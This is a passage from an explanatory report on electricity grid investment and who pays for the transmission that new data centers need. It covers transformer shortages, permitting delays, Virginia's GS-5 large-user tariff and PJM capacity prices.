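The IEA's headline totals combine transmission and distribution, so it is hard to tell which projects the money will help. In 2023 the agency called for countries to focus particularly on modernizing distribution grids. Several of the largest recent plans are for transmission, including Ofgem's and one in India for $91 billion by the financial year 2035–36. Countries are not necessarily neglecting distribution, where utilities usually spread the money over many small jobs that get little news coverage.

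### How much of the need comes from data centers

Data centers account for just under 9% of world demand growth. If they accounted for the same share of the extra $200 billion in the February estimate, their part would be about $17 billion a year.

Utilities build grids for peak demand, however, so data centers' share could be smaller or larger. Their extra consumption of 465 TWh equals a constant 53 GW. All other growth averages 563 GW, but if that average is 60% of its peak, as in some US grid areas, the peak is about 940 GW. Data centers would then account for only 5% of the growth in peak demand, because their demand is so steady. If they reserve twice the capacity they use on average, their share rises to 10%. These shares correspond to roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year.

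This is a rough estimate. It assumes that all of the increase in grid investment follows peak demand, although much of it is for connecting power plants or replacing old equipment. It also does not account for where the data centers are.

The IEA's own, broader estimate is that the energy sector invested more than $100 billion in supplying data centers in 2025, including power plants, on-site equipment and grid upgrades. Because grid upgrades are only part of that sum, dividing it by the $450 billion of grid investment would greatly overstate data centers' share.

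Data centers matter much more in the United States, where they account for about half of the growth in electricity demand. They could plausibly account for a similar share of the US grid investment that serves new demand, though not of the investment that replaces old lines. Other countries would need most of their planned grid expansion even without new data centers.

### What is in short supply

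In rich countries and China, the term "investment gap" is misleading because lack of money is not the main problem. Grid spending is on course to rise by about $100 billion in a single year, and investors put $565 billion into data centers in 2025, more than the world spent on grids. Yet almost 600 GW of late-stage renewable projects were stuck in connection queues that year. The IEA blames equipment shortages, slow permitting and poorly coordinated policies. If factories can't make more transformers and authorities don't approve more lines, extra money mostly pushes up prices.

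Money is a more serious limit in many developing economies. The IEA found in 2023 that grid investment had been falling in emerging and developing economies outside China, even though electricity demand was growing strongly. It said a central obstacle was utilities' poor finances in India and Indonesia, and the high cost of capital in much of sub-Saharan Africa.

Borrowing costs for energy companies in developing economies other than China are at least double those in advanced economies, according to the agency's 2026 investment report. If two utilities each borrow $1 billion for an identical line and repay it over 30 years, the one borrowing at 5% interest pays about $65 million a year and the one borrowing at 10% pays about $106 million. The second utility has to charge its customers 63% more for the same line, and those customers are usually poorer. Cheaper loans would help it build more,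 but they would do little for a Dutch network operator that can already borrow and is waiting for permits and electricians.

The world total doesn't show the differences between these cases. If China and the United States spent another $50 billion, the total would reach $600 billion, but the extra spending wouldn't help an African utility that can't afford a substation to build one, or free any capacity in Dublin or west London.

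## Why does it take so long to turn money into new lines?

A utility that has the money for a transmission line still has to choose a route, get permits, buy land rights, order equipment that has yet to be designed, and find crews. According to the IEA's comparison of grid upgrades, a new high-voltage line takes at least seven years. Grid infrastructure in general takes 5 to 15 years, compared with 1 to 3 for a data center.

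Planners therefore have to start work on a line before the customer exists. A data center announced today could open in 2029. Work on a line to serve it by then would have had to start between 2014 and 2024, and for most of that time few companies were planning AI sites that draw as much power as a city.

### One line, from need to operation

The Cardinal-Hickory Creek line runs about 100 miles from Dubuque County, Iowa, to the outskirts of Madison, Wisconsin. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) approved it in December 2011 as one of 17 projects meant largely to bring wind power from the plains to cities. It entered full service in September 2024, nearly 13 years after approval.

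| Period | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 – April 2018 | Route studies, design, public meetings, start of the federal environmental review | 6 years 4 months |
| April 2018 – May 2020 | Decisions by Wisconsin, Iowa and federal agencies | 2 years 1 month |
| May 2020 – 2021 | Land rights, equipment orders and site preparation | About 1 year |
| 2021 – September 2024 | Construction, with lawsuits over one river crossing | More than 3 years |

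The lawsuits concerned a stretch of just over a mile where the line crosses a national wildlife refuge on the Mississippi. A federal judge ruled against the crossing in January 2022, but the companies kept building on either side. An appeals court threw out that ruling in July 2023. The companies then arranged a land swap with the refuge's managers. Conservation groups sued again, but the swap went through in May 2024.

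The lawsuits added less time than the stages before them, though they got most of the attention. The companies had planned to finish in December 2023, so the line was about nine months late. More than six years had passed before they applied to Wisconsin for permission. Some of that time may have been slack, since MISO hadn't wanted the line until about 2020.

A line needs the consent of every jurisdiction it crosses, and one refusal can block the whole project, whereas a data center needs the consent of only one town. If a line needs 20 approvals, and each independently has a 95% chance of arriving on time, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 will.

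### What permitting reforms have changed

Permitting is the main cause of delay for transmission projects, particularly in advanced economies, according to the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). The United States, Britain and the European Union have all tried to speed up permitting.

In the United States, a law of June 2023 limits the most thorough kind of federal environmental review to two years. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to defer more to agencies when opponents challenge such reviews. Neither change would have helped Cardinal-Hickory Creek much. Its federal review took about three years, so the limit would have saved about one, but the line would still have had to wait for Iowa's approval, which came several months after the federal one. The 2022 ruling rested partly on a wildlife refuge law that the Supreme Court's decision didn't address. States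 still decide most routes, and the federal time limit doesn't apply to them.

Britain's Planning and Infrastructure Act became law in December 2025. It removes developers' legal duty to consult the public before applying for consent to build a major project, and gives opponents with hopeless cases fewer attempts to reach court. It also allows electricity bill discounts for people who live near new lines. The government's adviser on networks, Nick Winser, concluded in 2023 that Britain could cut the time for a new transmission line from as much as 14 years to seven.

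EU law has presumed since 2023 that renewable energy projects and the grid they need serve an overriding public interest, which makes it harder for objectors to stop them. In December 2025, the European Grids Package proposed binding time limits on grid permits. An EU directive takes effect in stages because each country has to write it into national law. Even then, the local permitting office may have no more staff than before.

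So far these reforms have changed procedures and deadlines, and it is too early to see their effect on finished lines. If a line takes seven years, one begun on the day the US law took effect would open in 2030. In 2022, when missing a deadline carried no real penalty, most connection studies in the United States were late, which is a reason to doubt that time limits work by themselves.

### When equipment holds up a line

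Equipment used to arrive before crews finished building. The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

Suppose a company gets its permits at the end of year six, orders a transformer then, and needs two years to build a line and a substation. A transformer that takes one year to arrive will be there in time, but one that takes three years will arrive at the end of year nine, a year after crews have finished everything else. The company could order it a year before getting the permits. But if the authorities then refuse the project or require a different design, the company will own a very expensive transformer that may not suit any other site.

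The IEA surveyed the industry in 2024 and found waits of up to four years for large transformers and two to three years for cables. The wait for direct-current cables, which suit long distances and undersea routes, was more than five years. In the United States, the average wait for a power transformer was 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, ten weeks less than in the previous quarter, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*.

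Newer figures suggest that waits have stopped growing but are still long. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026), published in May, puts the wait for the largest transformers at more than two years. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, which summarizes Rystad's research, adds that prices and waits barely rose over the past year and that waits could start to fall within 12 months. In October, Electrifying Canada's *Securing Canada’s Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) still put the wait for large transformers at two to four years.

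| | IEA survey, 2024 | Rystad Energy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a large transformer | Up to 4 years | 2–3 years in Europe and North America, 3–6 in some cases |
| Transformer prices | Up about 75% since 2019, after inflation | Up 1–3% during 2025 |
| Cable prices | Nearly doubled since 2019, after inflation | Up about 12% during 2025 |

Transformer prices rose less than consumer prices in 2025, so in real terms they fell slightly from a very high level. Cables kept getting more expensive because copper and aluminum did.

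### Why factories don't simply make more

A large power transformer can be the size of a two-story house and weigh 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). It has to match the voltage on each side, the power it will carry and the fault currents at its substation. Manufacturers therefore design, test and certify each one individually, as Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* explains. Delivery can take months more, because the United States has only about ten railcars that can carry the heaviest loads.

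Manufacturers that want to expand face similar delays. Bruno Melles, head of Hitachi Energy's transformer business, says in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that specialized factory equipment can take two to four years to arrive. New engineers also need time to learn custom design. Transformer cores require grain-oriented electrical steel, which only one mill in the United States makes. The crystals in this steel line up so that it magnetizes easily in one direction and wastes little energy.

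Manufacturers are also wary of expanding. Demand for grid equipment was flat for about a decade, and some factories closed. RMI attributes the cautious pace of new investment to earlier booms and busts. A factory ordered now might open in 2029 and would need many years of orders to pay for itself, so a manufacturer that expects the boom to end by 2030 has good reason to raise prices rather than add capacity.

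Prices suggest that a shortage of factory slots matters more than the cost of steel. The special steel makes up about 20% of the cost of a transformer, according to Ifri (2026), a French research institute. If its share was the same in 2019, the steel's price would have had to rise by 375% to explain a 75% increase in transformer prices by itself. Copper and wages explain some of the rest, but Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that suppliers' profit margins on power transformers have risen fourfold.

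### Is there a world shortage of transformers?

The shortage is much worse in Europe and North America than elsewhere. Rystad counts about 400 factories worldwide that can together make 4,700 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of power transformers a year. Manufacturers added around 90 GVA of capacity in 2025 and expect to add nearly 200 GVA in 2026, which would raise the total by about 4%. Turkey, China, South Korea and India have spare capacity. The Chinese manufacturer JSHP Transformer has reportedly delivered very large units to the United States in a year, while some American and European manufacturers quote three to six years.

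Patrick Tarver, a US broker, goes further in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, saying "There is not a shortage." He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, and blames utilities for buying only from companies they know. Tarver earns a 12% to 15% margin on such sales, and his estimate excludes the time spent on design. But the Chinese delivery times partly support his claim.

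Utilities want suppliers with a track record because a failed transformer can leave a city short of power for months. They also have to meet rules on cybersecurity and domestic content. US tariffs make imports more expensive, and projects with Chinese-linked equipment can lose federal tax credits. Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025, but this was probably a shortage of transformers that US buyers were willing and allowed to use.

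Manufacturers are adding US factories, but RMI doesn't expect those announced so far to close the gap by 2030. Siemens Energy plans to start production in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027. Hitachi Energy is building a plant in Virginia, due by 2028, that should be the largest in the US for large power transformers. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) reports that the company is also planning a Mississippi factory for units of 10 to 160 MVA. The largest of these could supply a data center of about 150 MW, but the main transmission substations need larger units.

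Materials could become the next limit. In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) calculated how much transformer and converter capacity the United States will need by 2030, including replacements. They converted that capacity into tons of each material and compared the totals with the supply likely to reach the equipment's manufacturers. With high demand growth, the country would be about 28% short of the equipment it needs in 2030, and copper would begin to limit production in 2027.

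*JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that the shortfall for transformers alone would be almost 15%, or about 25% if trade with unstable partners collapsed. With modest growth, there would be enough transformers. Yao and Dvorkin used materials as a stand-in for factory capacity because manufacturers keep their production data private, so their study can't show whether there will be enough factory slots.

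The copper result also depends on who else is buying. An ordinary transformer contains about 66 tons of copper per GVA, so even 4,700 GVA would need only around 310,000 tons, roughly 1% of what the world uses in a year. Transformer makers could outbid many other users if their customers accepted higher prices. Data center transformers, though, need more than four times as much copper per GVA.

Data center companies can afford to outbid utilities. Recent European orders for transformers of 50 to 100 MVA cost $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, so a 100 MVA unit costs about $3 million to $3.5 million. A 100 MW data center with revenue of $8 million a year per megawatt earns about $2.2 million a day, so the extra cost of paying double for the transformer would be less than two days of revenue. A small utility would have to justify the same premium to its regulator.

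Buyers can get more from existing factories by ordering the same design repeatedly. Kaufmann Electric, a German company that builds substations, uses one transformer design for about 80% of its projects. Utilities are also signing framework agreements, in which they commit to a volume over several years instead of ordering project by project. These agreements give manufacturers a reason to expand, but they favor large buyers and may leave smaller ones with whatever production slots remain.

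### Who will build the lines?

About 8 million people worldwide build, maintain and operate grids, and the IEA estimates that the industry will need at least 1.5 million more by 2030. That is 19% more workers, not counting replacements for people who leave. If 3% retired each year for five years, utilities and contractors would have to recruit another 1.2 million, for a total of 2.7 million.

Training also takes time. An apprenticeship for US line workers typically lasts about four years, so someone who starts in early 2027 will qualify around the end of 2030. A country can import a transformer from Korea much more easily than a crew that knows its safety rules and equipment. Utilities can borrow crews from their neighbors, as they do after storms, but this helps less when everyone is building at once.

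### Why delay costs poorer countries more

Delays add more to a project's cost when interest rates are high. Suppose a utility has spent $200 million on land, design and equipment when a dispute stops work for three years. The delay adds about $32 million to the cost at 5% interest and $66 million at 10%. The conflict in the Middle East has pushed up long-term borrowing costs, and the IEA expects expensive financing to hurt developing economies most.

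Many state utilities lose money on the electricity they already sell. Suppose a utility pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for power, loses 20% of it to theft and the resistance of old wires, charges 8 cents for the rest and collects 90% of its bills. For every 100 kWh it buys, it spends $6.00 and collects $5.76, a loss of 24 cents before paying for wages, repairs or loans. A new line that brings more customers on the same terms would increase the loss.

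No lender will finance that line cheaply without a government guarantee, and a government with heavy debts may be unable to give one. The utility is also unlikely to get a framework agreement, because manufacturers want buyers who will still be able to pay in three years. The IEA recommends that countries pool their orders and work with smaller suppliers. For more than 20 years, Brazil has auctioned long concessions to companies that build and run lines for a regular payment, so its utilities don't have to borrow for them. This would be harder in a country with an insolvent utility, because investors need to trust whoever pays them.

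Cheaper finance would help, but in the example above the utility's losses are the bigger problem. The utility would need higher prices, better meters or less theft before it could repay even a cheap loan. Governments often hold prices down because voters are poor.

### What could other countries copy from China?

China has built lines on a scale no Western country has matched. In January 2016, State Grid began building a 1,100-kilovolt line that runs about 3,300 km from Xinjiang, in the far west, to Anhui, in the east. It entered service in September 2019. The Cardinal-Hickory Creek line is one-twentieth as long but took almost as much time to build. This comparison leaves out planning, for which China's dates are harder to establish.

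Some of the reasons China builds lines quickly would be hard to copy elsewhere, and many voters wouldn't want to copy them. State Grid, a state company that can borrow cheaply, plans, pays for, builds and runs most of the network. The central government approves the main routes, and people who live along them have few ways to object in court.

Other countries could more easily copy China's practice of planning power plants and lines together. The IEA describes a "green channel" that speeds up planning and construction of lines of 500 kilovolts or more for large groups of new wind and solar farms. The lines and the plants belong to one plan, so work on a line doesn't have to wait for each developer to apply. Texas did something similar without China's political system. After a 2005 law, regulators chose zones for wind power, and companies finished about 3,600 miles of lines to them by early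 2014. That took eight or nine years and produced far more line than Cardinal-Hickory Creek. Texas had the advantage of not needing any other state's approval.

Any large utility could also place steady orders and reuse designs, which would help with the transformer shortage. China has also cut connection times for large loads by more than 40% through a policy called "Three Provinces", according to the IEA.

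Even this pace hasn't kept up with China's wind and solar farms. Grid bottlenecks forced operators to curtail 4.1% of the country's wind power and 3.2% of its solar power in 2024, and both shares rose above 5% in 2025, according to preliminary data.

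## Who pays for the grid that data centers need?

Electricity customers pay for new lines and substations through their bills, usually over several decades. A data center pays part of the cost as a customer, and in some places it also pays upfront for the equipment that connects it. Households and other businesses pay the rest. Their share depends on how regulators divide the cost and how much power the data center ends up using.

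Data centers can also raise the price of power itself. That is a separate effect, and network charges do little to control it.

### How a utility recovers its costs

A utility that runs a grid usually has a local monopoly, so a regulator sets its prices. The regulator starts with the revenue the utility needs in a year:

Required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × asset base)

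Operating costs include wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over its working life. The asset base is what the utility has invested, minus the depreciation so far. The return on it covers interest for lenders and profit for shareholders.

A $500 million upgrade that lasts 40 years would depreciate by $12.5 million a year. Under the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), Dominion finances about 52% of its assets with shareholders' money and may earn 9.8% on that part. If it borrows the rest at 5%, the average return is about 7.5%, or $37.5 million in the first year. Customers would therefore pay $50 million that year, before taxes and maintenance, and less each year as the upgrade depreciates.

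On similar terms, the extra $600 billion of grid investment that the IEA's February estimate implies for 2026 to 2030 would add about $60 billion a year to the world's electricity bills. Spread over the demand the IEA expects in 2030, that is less than 0.2 cents per kWh. But because customers don't share the cost worldwide, those served by a utility with many new data centers could pay far more than the average, and most others would pay less.

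The regulator then divides the required revenue among classes of customers, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users. It generally allocates fuel costs by how much energy each class uses and network costs by how much each class demands at peak times.

### Why the formula favors building

A utility's shareholders earn a return on equipment but not on operating costs, which the utility passes on to customers. Suppose a utility could relieve a congested route with a $500 million line or with $10 million of power flow controllers on the existing lines. On Dominion's terms, the line would earn shareholders about $25 million a year and cost customers about $50 million a year. The controllers would earn shareholders about $0.5 million a year and cost customers about $1 million. If the utility instead paid a battery owner to discharge at peak times, its shareholders would earn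 nothing.

Only part of the $25 million is a gain, because shareholders have to put $260 million into the line and could have invested it elsewhere. Building is especially attractive to them when the allowed return is higher than they would need for a similar risk, but experts disagree widely about how much they would need. In the Virginia case, recommendations ranged from 6.01% by the advocacy group Clean Virginia to 10.4% by Dominion. If investors would have accepted 8%, the extra 1.8 percentage points would earn them about $4.7 million a year.

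Regulators can refuse to let a utility recover wasteful spending, and the allowed return isn't guaranteed, as when Dominion earned less than its authorized 9.7% in 2023 and 2024. But a utility that passes its fuel costs on to customers gains little when better use of a line makes power cheaper. This helps explain why utilities have been slow to adopt dynamic line rating, even where it pays for itself within a year.

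Regulators can change the incentive. Britain's regulator sets network companies a combined budget for equipment and operating costs and lets them keep part of any savings, so they have less reason to prefer building. Latitude Media's *Grid efficiency could save utility customers more than $110 billion* reports an estimate by the consultancy Brattle Group that a typical mid-size US utility could serve 1 GW of new demand with flexible data centers and small local resources, with rates 4.8% lower than if it only built new infrastructure. A group that campaigns for better use of the grid helped commission the estimate.

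### The connection and the network behind it

Utilities usually charge a data center for the line and substation that only it uses. All customers usually share the cost of upgrades deeper in the network, such as a new high-voltage line 50 km away.

Sharing the cost of an upgrade is reasonable when everyone benefits, for example because the grid becomes more reliable or a region gains access to cheaper power plants. It is harder to defend when a utility builds the upgrade for one customer. In a 2026 Virginia case, the governor's administration argued that a large customer should pay for any upgrade that "would not have been triggered but for" its demand, according to News From The States.

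That test works well for a substation outside the data center's gate, but not for a shared line. Suppose three 300 MW data centers want to use a line with room for 600 MW. If any one dropped out, the line wouldn't need an upgrade, so the test assigns the whole cost to each. The regulator could charge only the last to arrive, but that data center would be paying for a shortage the other two helped create.

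### When a 1 GW campus takes only 300 MW

Suppose a utility builds the $500 million upgrade for a 1 GW data center campus and, for simplicity, that the upgrade costs $50 million every year. If the utility charges the campus $50,000 a year for each megawatt it uses, the campus covers the whole yearly cost when it uses the full 1 GW.

Then a tenant pulls out and the campus takes only 300 MW, so it pays $15 million a year. The utility is still entitled to recover its costs, so other customers pay the remaining $35 million. If the campus has a contract to pay for at least 85% of its 1 GW, it pays $42.5 million and the others pay $7.5 million.

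| What the campus does | Campus pays per year | Others pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 1,000 MW | $50 million | $0 |
| Takes 300 MW, no minimum payment | $15 million | $35 million |
| Takes 300 MW, 85% minimum | $42.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Closes, no minimum payment | $0 | $50 million |

Over 14 years at 300 MW, the contract would save other customers $385 million. But the upgrade lasts 40 years, and at the end of year 14 the utility would still have $325 million of its cost to recover. If the campus then closed, other customers would have to pay that amount unless another large user took its place.

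In practice, a utility also normally bases its charges on the average cost of its whole network, not on the cost of one customer's upgrade. If the average charge were $30,000 per megawatt, the campus would pay a minimum of $25.5 million a year, and other customers would have to cover the remaining $24.5 million of the upgrade's cost. If it were $80,000, the campus would pay $68 million, which is $18 million more than its upgrade costs, and everyone else's bills could fall. A minimum payment protects other customers if a data center uses less power than planned, but not if its upgrade is unusually expensive.

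### Dominion's contract for large users

In November 2025, Virginia's regulators approved a new customer class, GS-5, largely as Dominion had proposed it. It covers customers that use power steadily and have a demand of at least 25 MW, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New customers must sign 14-year contracts, which can include up to four years to reach full demand. They must pay transmission and distribution charges on at least 85% of their contracted capacity, and generation charges on at least 60%. The lower minimum for generation makes sense because Dominion can use an idle power plant to serve other customers, while a substation built for one campus may have no other user.

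A customer that closes early owes the minimum payments for the rest of the contract. To secure these payments, Dominion requires collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, reduced by up to 70% for companies with good credit. For the 1 GW campus, that is $1.5 billion, or $450 million with the full reduction. Dominion releases one-fourteenth of the collateral each year. As with a large application deposit, Microsoft can meet this requirement more easily than a small developer can.

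With three years' notice, a customer can reduce its contracted capacity by 20% for free, and by another 30% if someone else takes over that capacity. If the campus in the example cut its contract to 800 MW, its minimum payment would fall to $34 million a year and the others would pay $16 million.

Dominion's figures for 2024 show why regulators wanted a separate class. Dominion earned a 3.01% return on its transmission assets from the customers that will move into GS-5, and 22.41% from the other large users in their old class, GS-4. If every class paid in proportion to its costs, these returns would be equal. The gap suggests that data centers were underpaying, but its size is uncertain because the study divided costs by a different method from the one used to set transmission rates.

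The regulators also limited how much of Dominion's forecast spending on data centers could go into its rates. They counted only projects that had signed for electric service or reached the construction contract stage, which keeps the cost of many phantom requests out of household bills. Even so, the decision raised a typical household's bill by $11.24 a month in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027. They attributed the increases partly to the cost of materials and labor.

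Other states are adopting similar terms. Ohio has a minimum-payment tariff, and Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long contracts from large new users.

### Who pays for the lines in Virginia?

GS-5 did not settle who should pay for new transmission equipment. *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that Dominion had been spreading even the cost of data centers' own substations across all its customers. At a July 2026 hearing, a lawyer for the commission said that any method of dividing the costs would leave a "glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of large new users (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*).

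On July 31 the commission ordered Dominion to make large new users pay upfront for whatever part of the cost of connecting them to the grid, including substations and lines, their regular transmission charges don't cover. Utility Dive reports that it also assigned more of the existing transmission costs to large users. That cut a planned increase for a typical household from $2.90 to $0.94 a month. Aton reports that the order should shift hundreds of millions of dollars in costs away from the public.

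How regulators divide existing costs can affect bills even more. In February, the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026) estimated that another change in cost allocation, proposed in legislation, would cut the typical household bill by about $5.52 a month in 2027. That is nearly 4% of what such a household paid in July 2025. Other customers would pay what households saved, because the total cost would stay the same.

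The July order doesn't settle who pays for upgrades deeper in the network, which cost billions of dollars. The commission may later add these costs to each data center's upfront payment or spread them across the GS-5 class. Spreading them would avoid deciding which data center caused which upgrade and would keep the costs away from households. Dominion had until October to propose its new policy, and Microsoft had until November to appeal, according to *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision* (DiGangi, 2026).

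### What technology companies have pledged

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* reports. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they promised to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers and to pay for all the new power delivery infrastructure those data centers need. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not". Dominion's minimum payment follows the same principle, but the pledge doesn't set a percentage.

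The companies' pledge is voluntary, not a legal requirement, according to Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*. The proclamation doesn't define how far into the network the pledge extends, so a company could pay for its own substation and claim to have fulfilled the pledge, while its neighbors expected it to pay for the line supplying that substation too.

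Four months after signing the pledge, Amazon opposed mandatory payments for transmission equipment in Virginia and argued that developers should be able to pay voluntarily in exchange for a faster connection. Google also supported voluntary payments. This doesn't prove that either company would refuse to pay, and both had reason to want control over the terms. But households can rely on a tariff more than on a pledge, and a tariff also covers developers that never signed the pledge.

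*Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reports that energy market experts doubted the pledge would shield households from higher costs. Even a company that pays all its own bills can raise other customers' bills if its demand pushes up the market price of power.

### How data centers can lower rates

Suppose a utility's network costs $1 billion a year and its customers use 20 TWh, so the network adds 5 cents to the price of each kWh. A new data center uses another 5 TWh. If serving it adds $50 million a year to the network's costs, the average network cost falls to 4.2 cents per kWh. If serving it adds $500 million, the average rises to 6 cents. The average stays at 5 cents if serving it adds $250 million, which is 5 cents for each kWh the data center uses.

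Across the whole electricity system, new demand lowers the average price if serving it costs less than the current average, according to EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026). This is more likely where the grid has spare capacity and the data center is close to strong lines and uses power steadily. It is less likely where the utility needs expensive new plants and lines, or where the data center closes early or takes a long time to reach full use. Households benefit only if regulators also make the data center pay at least what it costs to serve.

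Until 2024, most of the US evidence suggested that growth in electricity demand lowered rates. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared states from 2019 to 2024 and found that a 10% increase in demand was associated with average prices about 0.6 cents per kWh lower, after inflation. This correlation doesn't show that growth caused the lower prices, since large users may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap.

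*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tries to solve this problem with a 1947 map of planned interstate highways. Data centers tend to be built near fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow the highways, but today's electricity prices could not have influenced the routes planned in 1947. The three economists used the length of planned highway in each state to predict its data center growth, then compared that prediction with electricity prices, allowing for population and economic output. They estimated that 10% more data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 1.2%.

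The result is good evidence that data centers didn't raise average household rates much from 2015 to 2024, but weaker evidence that they lowered them. Simpler comparisons within states or regions gave an effect close to zero, and the highway method works only if highways have no other link to electricity prices. One possible link is that states with long highways also need long power lines. The method also misses any effect on prices nationwide, such as a rise in the price of gas.

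Local results can differ from the average. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in a subset of US counties after their first data center opened. E3 also notes that the Berkeley result doesn't hold in PJM's region.

### How data centers have raised power prices

PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year, at a price set by auction. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 and $269.92 for the next, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It has since stayed between $325 and $334, held down by a price cap. For a household that draws 2 kW at peak times, a rise from $28.92 to $325 adds about $18 a month if its supplier passes on the full cost.

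Data centers caused much of this increase. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction to them, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions, according to Carrier Management (2026). But customers don't pay the full auction cost, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price (PJM, 2026).

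Much of the extra cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reports that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers in the December 2025 auction, including $6.2 billion for sites not yet built. If some of those turn out to be phantom requests, customers will have paid to keep power plants available for demand that never appeared. Virginia's GS-5 contract offers limited protection against this, because regulators left PJM capacity costs out of its minimum generation charge.

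Network charges have played a much smaller part in the recent price increase. Monitoring Analytics (2026) reports that the total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose by 50.3% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its breakdown implies that energy accounted for about 60% of the increase, capacity for about a third and transmission for less than 3%. Energy costs also depend on fuel prices, so data centers aren't responsible for the whole rise in those costs. Transmission charges could rise later, as utilities finish new lines.

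The PJM figures are consistent with the studies that found lower rates, because those studies end in 2024 and the first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. According to a presentation by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, earlier demand growth could use abundant, low-cost energy and spread existing costs over more customers, while demand in PJM is now growing faster than supply. Watten and colleagues also warn that a shortage of turbines or transformers could reverse their result.

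### What a fair network charge would leave

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if developers built all 371 data center projects announced in Texas, totaling 38.9 GW, by 2030. Household electricity costs would rise by 1.64 cents per kWh between May and October, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. About two-thirds of the increase (1.12 cents) would come from higher wholesale power prices and the rest (0.52 cents) from transmission charges.

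Developers are unlikely to build every project, but the increase in power prices doesn't shrink in proportion to demand. With a quarter of the data center demand, prices would still rise by 0.67 cents. The model uses a simplified grid and assumes perfect foresight, so its figures are not forecasts.

The transmission upgrades in the model cost $2.7 billion a year, of which data centers pay about $0.8 billion. Other customers pay the remaining 70%, because Texas divides transmission costs according to each customer's demand during the system's peak in each of four summer months. If data centers' demand didn't count toward those peaks, the increase for households would reach 1.87 cents. A data center can similarly reduce its share by running its own generators during the peaks. Texas Senate Bill 6 requires a review of this way of dividing costs.

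The upgrades also benefit other customers. When Zhou and colleagues let the model build only power plants and batteries, with new gas plants limited to existing gas plant sites, power cost $7.35 per MWh more than when the model could also build lines. That is at least twice the transmission charge for a customer with steady demand. Making data centers pay for every line could therefore leave other customers better off than if no one built the lines. But it would remove only the 0.52 cents from household costs. To reduce the other 1.12 cents, Texas would need more power plants in the right places, or data centers that use less when power is scarce. In the 2023 weather case, allowing new gas plants next to the data centers cut the total increase to 0.92 cents.

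## What happens when data centers build their own power supply?

A data center with its own power supply can open before the grid has the capacity to serve it, but its electricity usually costs more. Most companies that build this way still want a grid connection later. On-site power, also called behind-the-meter supply, means generation or storage at the customer's site. In the United States, most of the planned on-site capacity would burn gas.

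### Who still needs a place in the queue?

Most sites use their own generators only until the grid connection is ready. A utility in Virginia told Vantage Data Centers that it couldn't connect one of the company's sites for many years, so Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines. They have supplied all the site's power since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Vantage plans to connect to the grid eventually, so it still needs a place in the queue. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the site connects to the grid after 48 to 60 months. The operator then keeps a smaller set of generators for emergencies.

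Other sites keep their own plant permanently and draw a limited amount from the grid. Texas has had rules for this since July 2026. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW data center that never draws more than 100 MW from the grid. ERCOT sets that limit in its batch study, so the site still has to queue. It can use the 100 MW from the first day and expand as each generator starts up. If the owner wants to sell surplus power, the generators need a separate study, which sets how much they can export.

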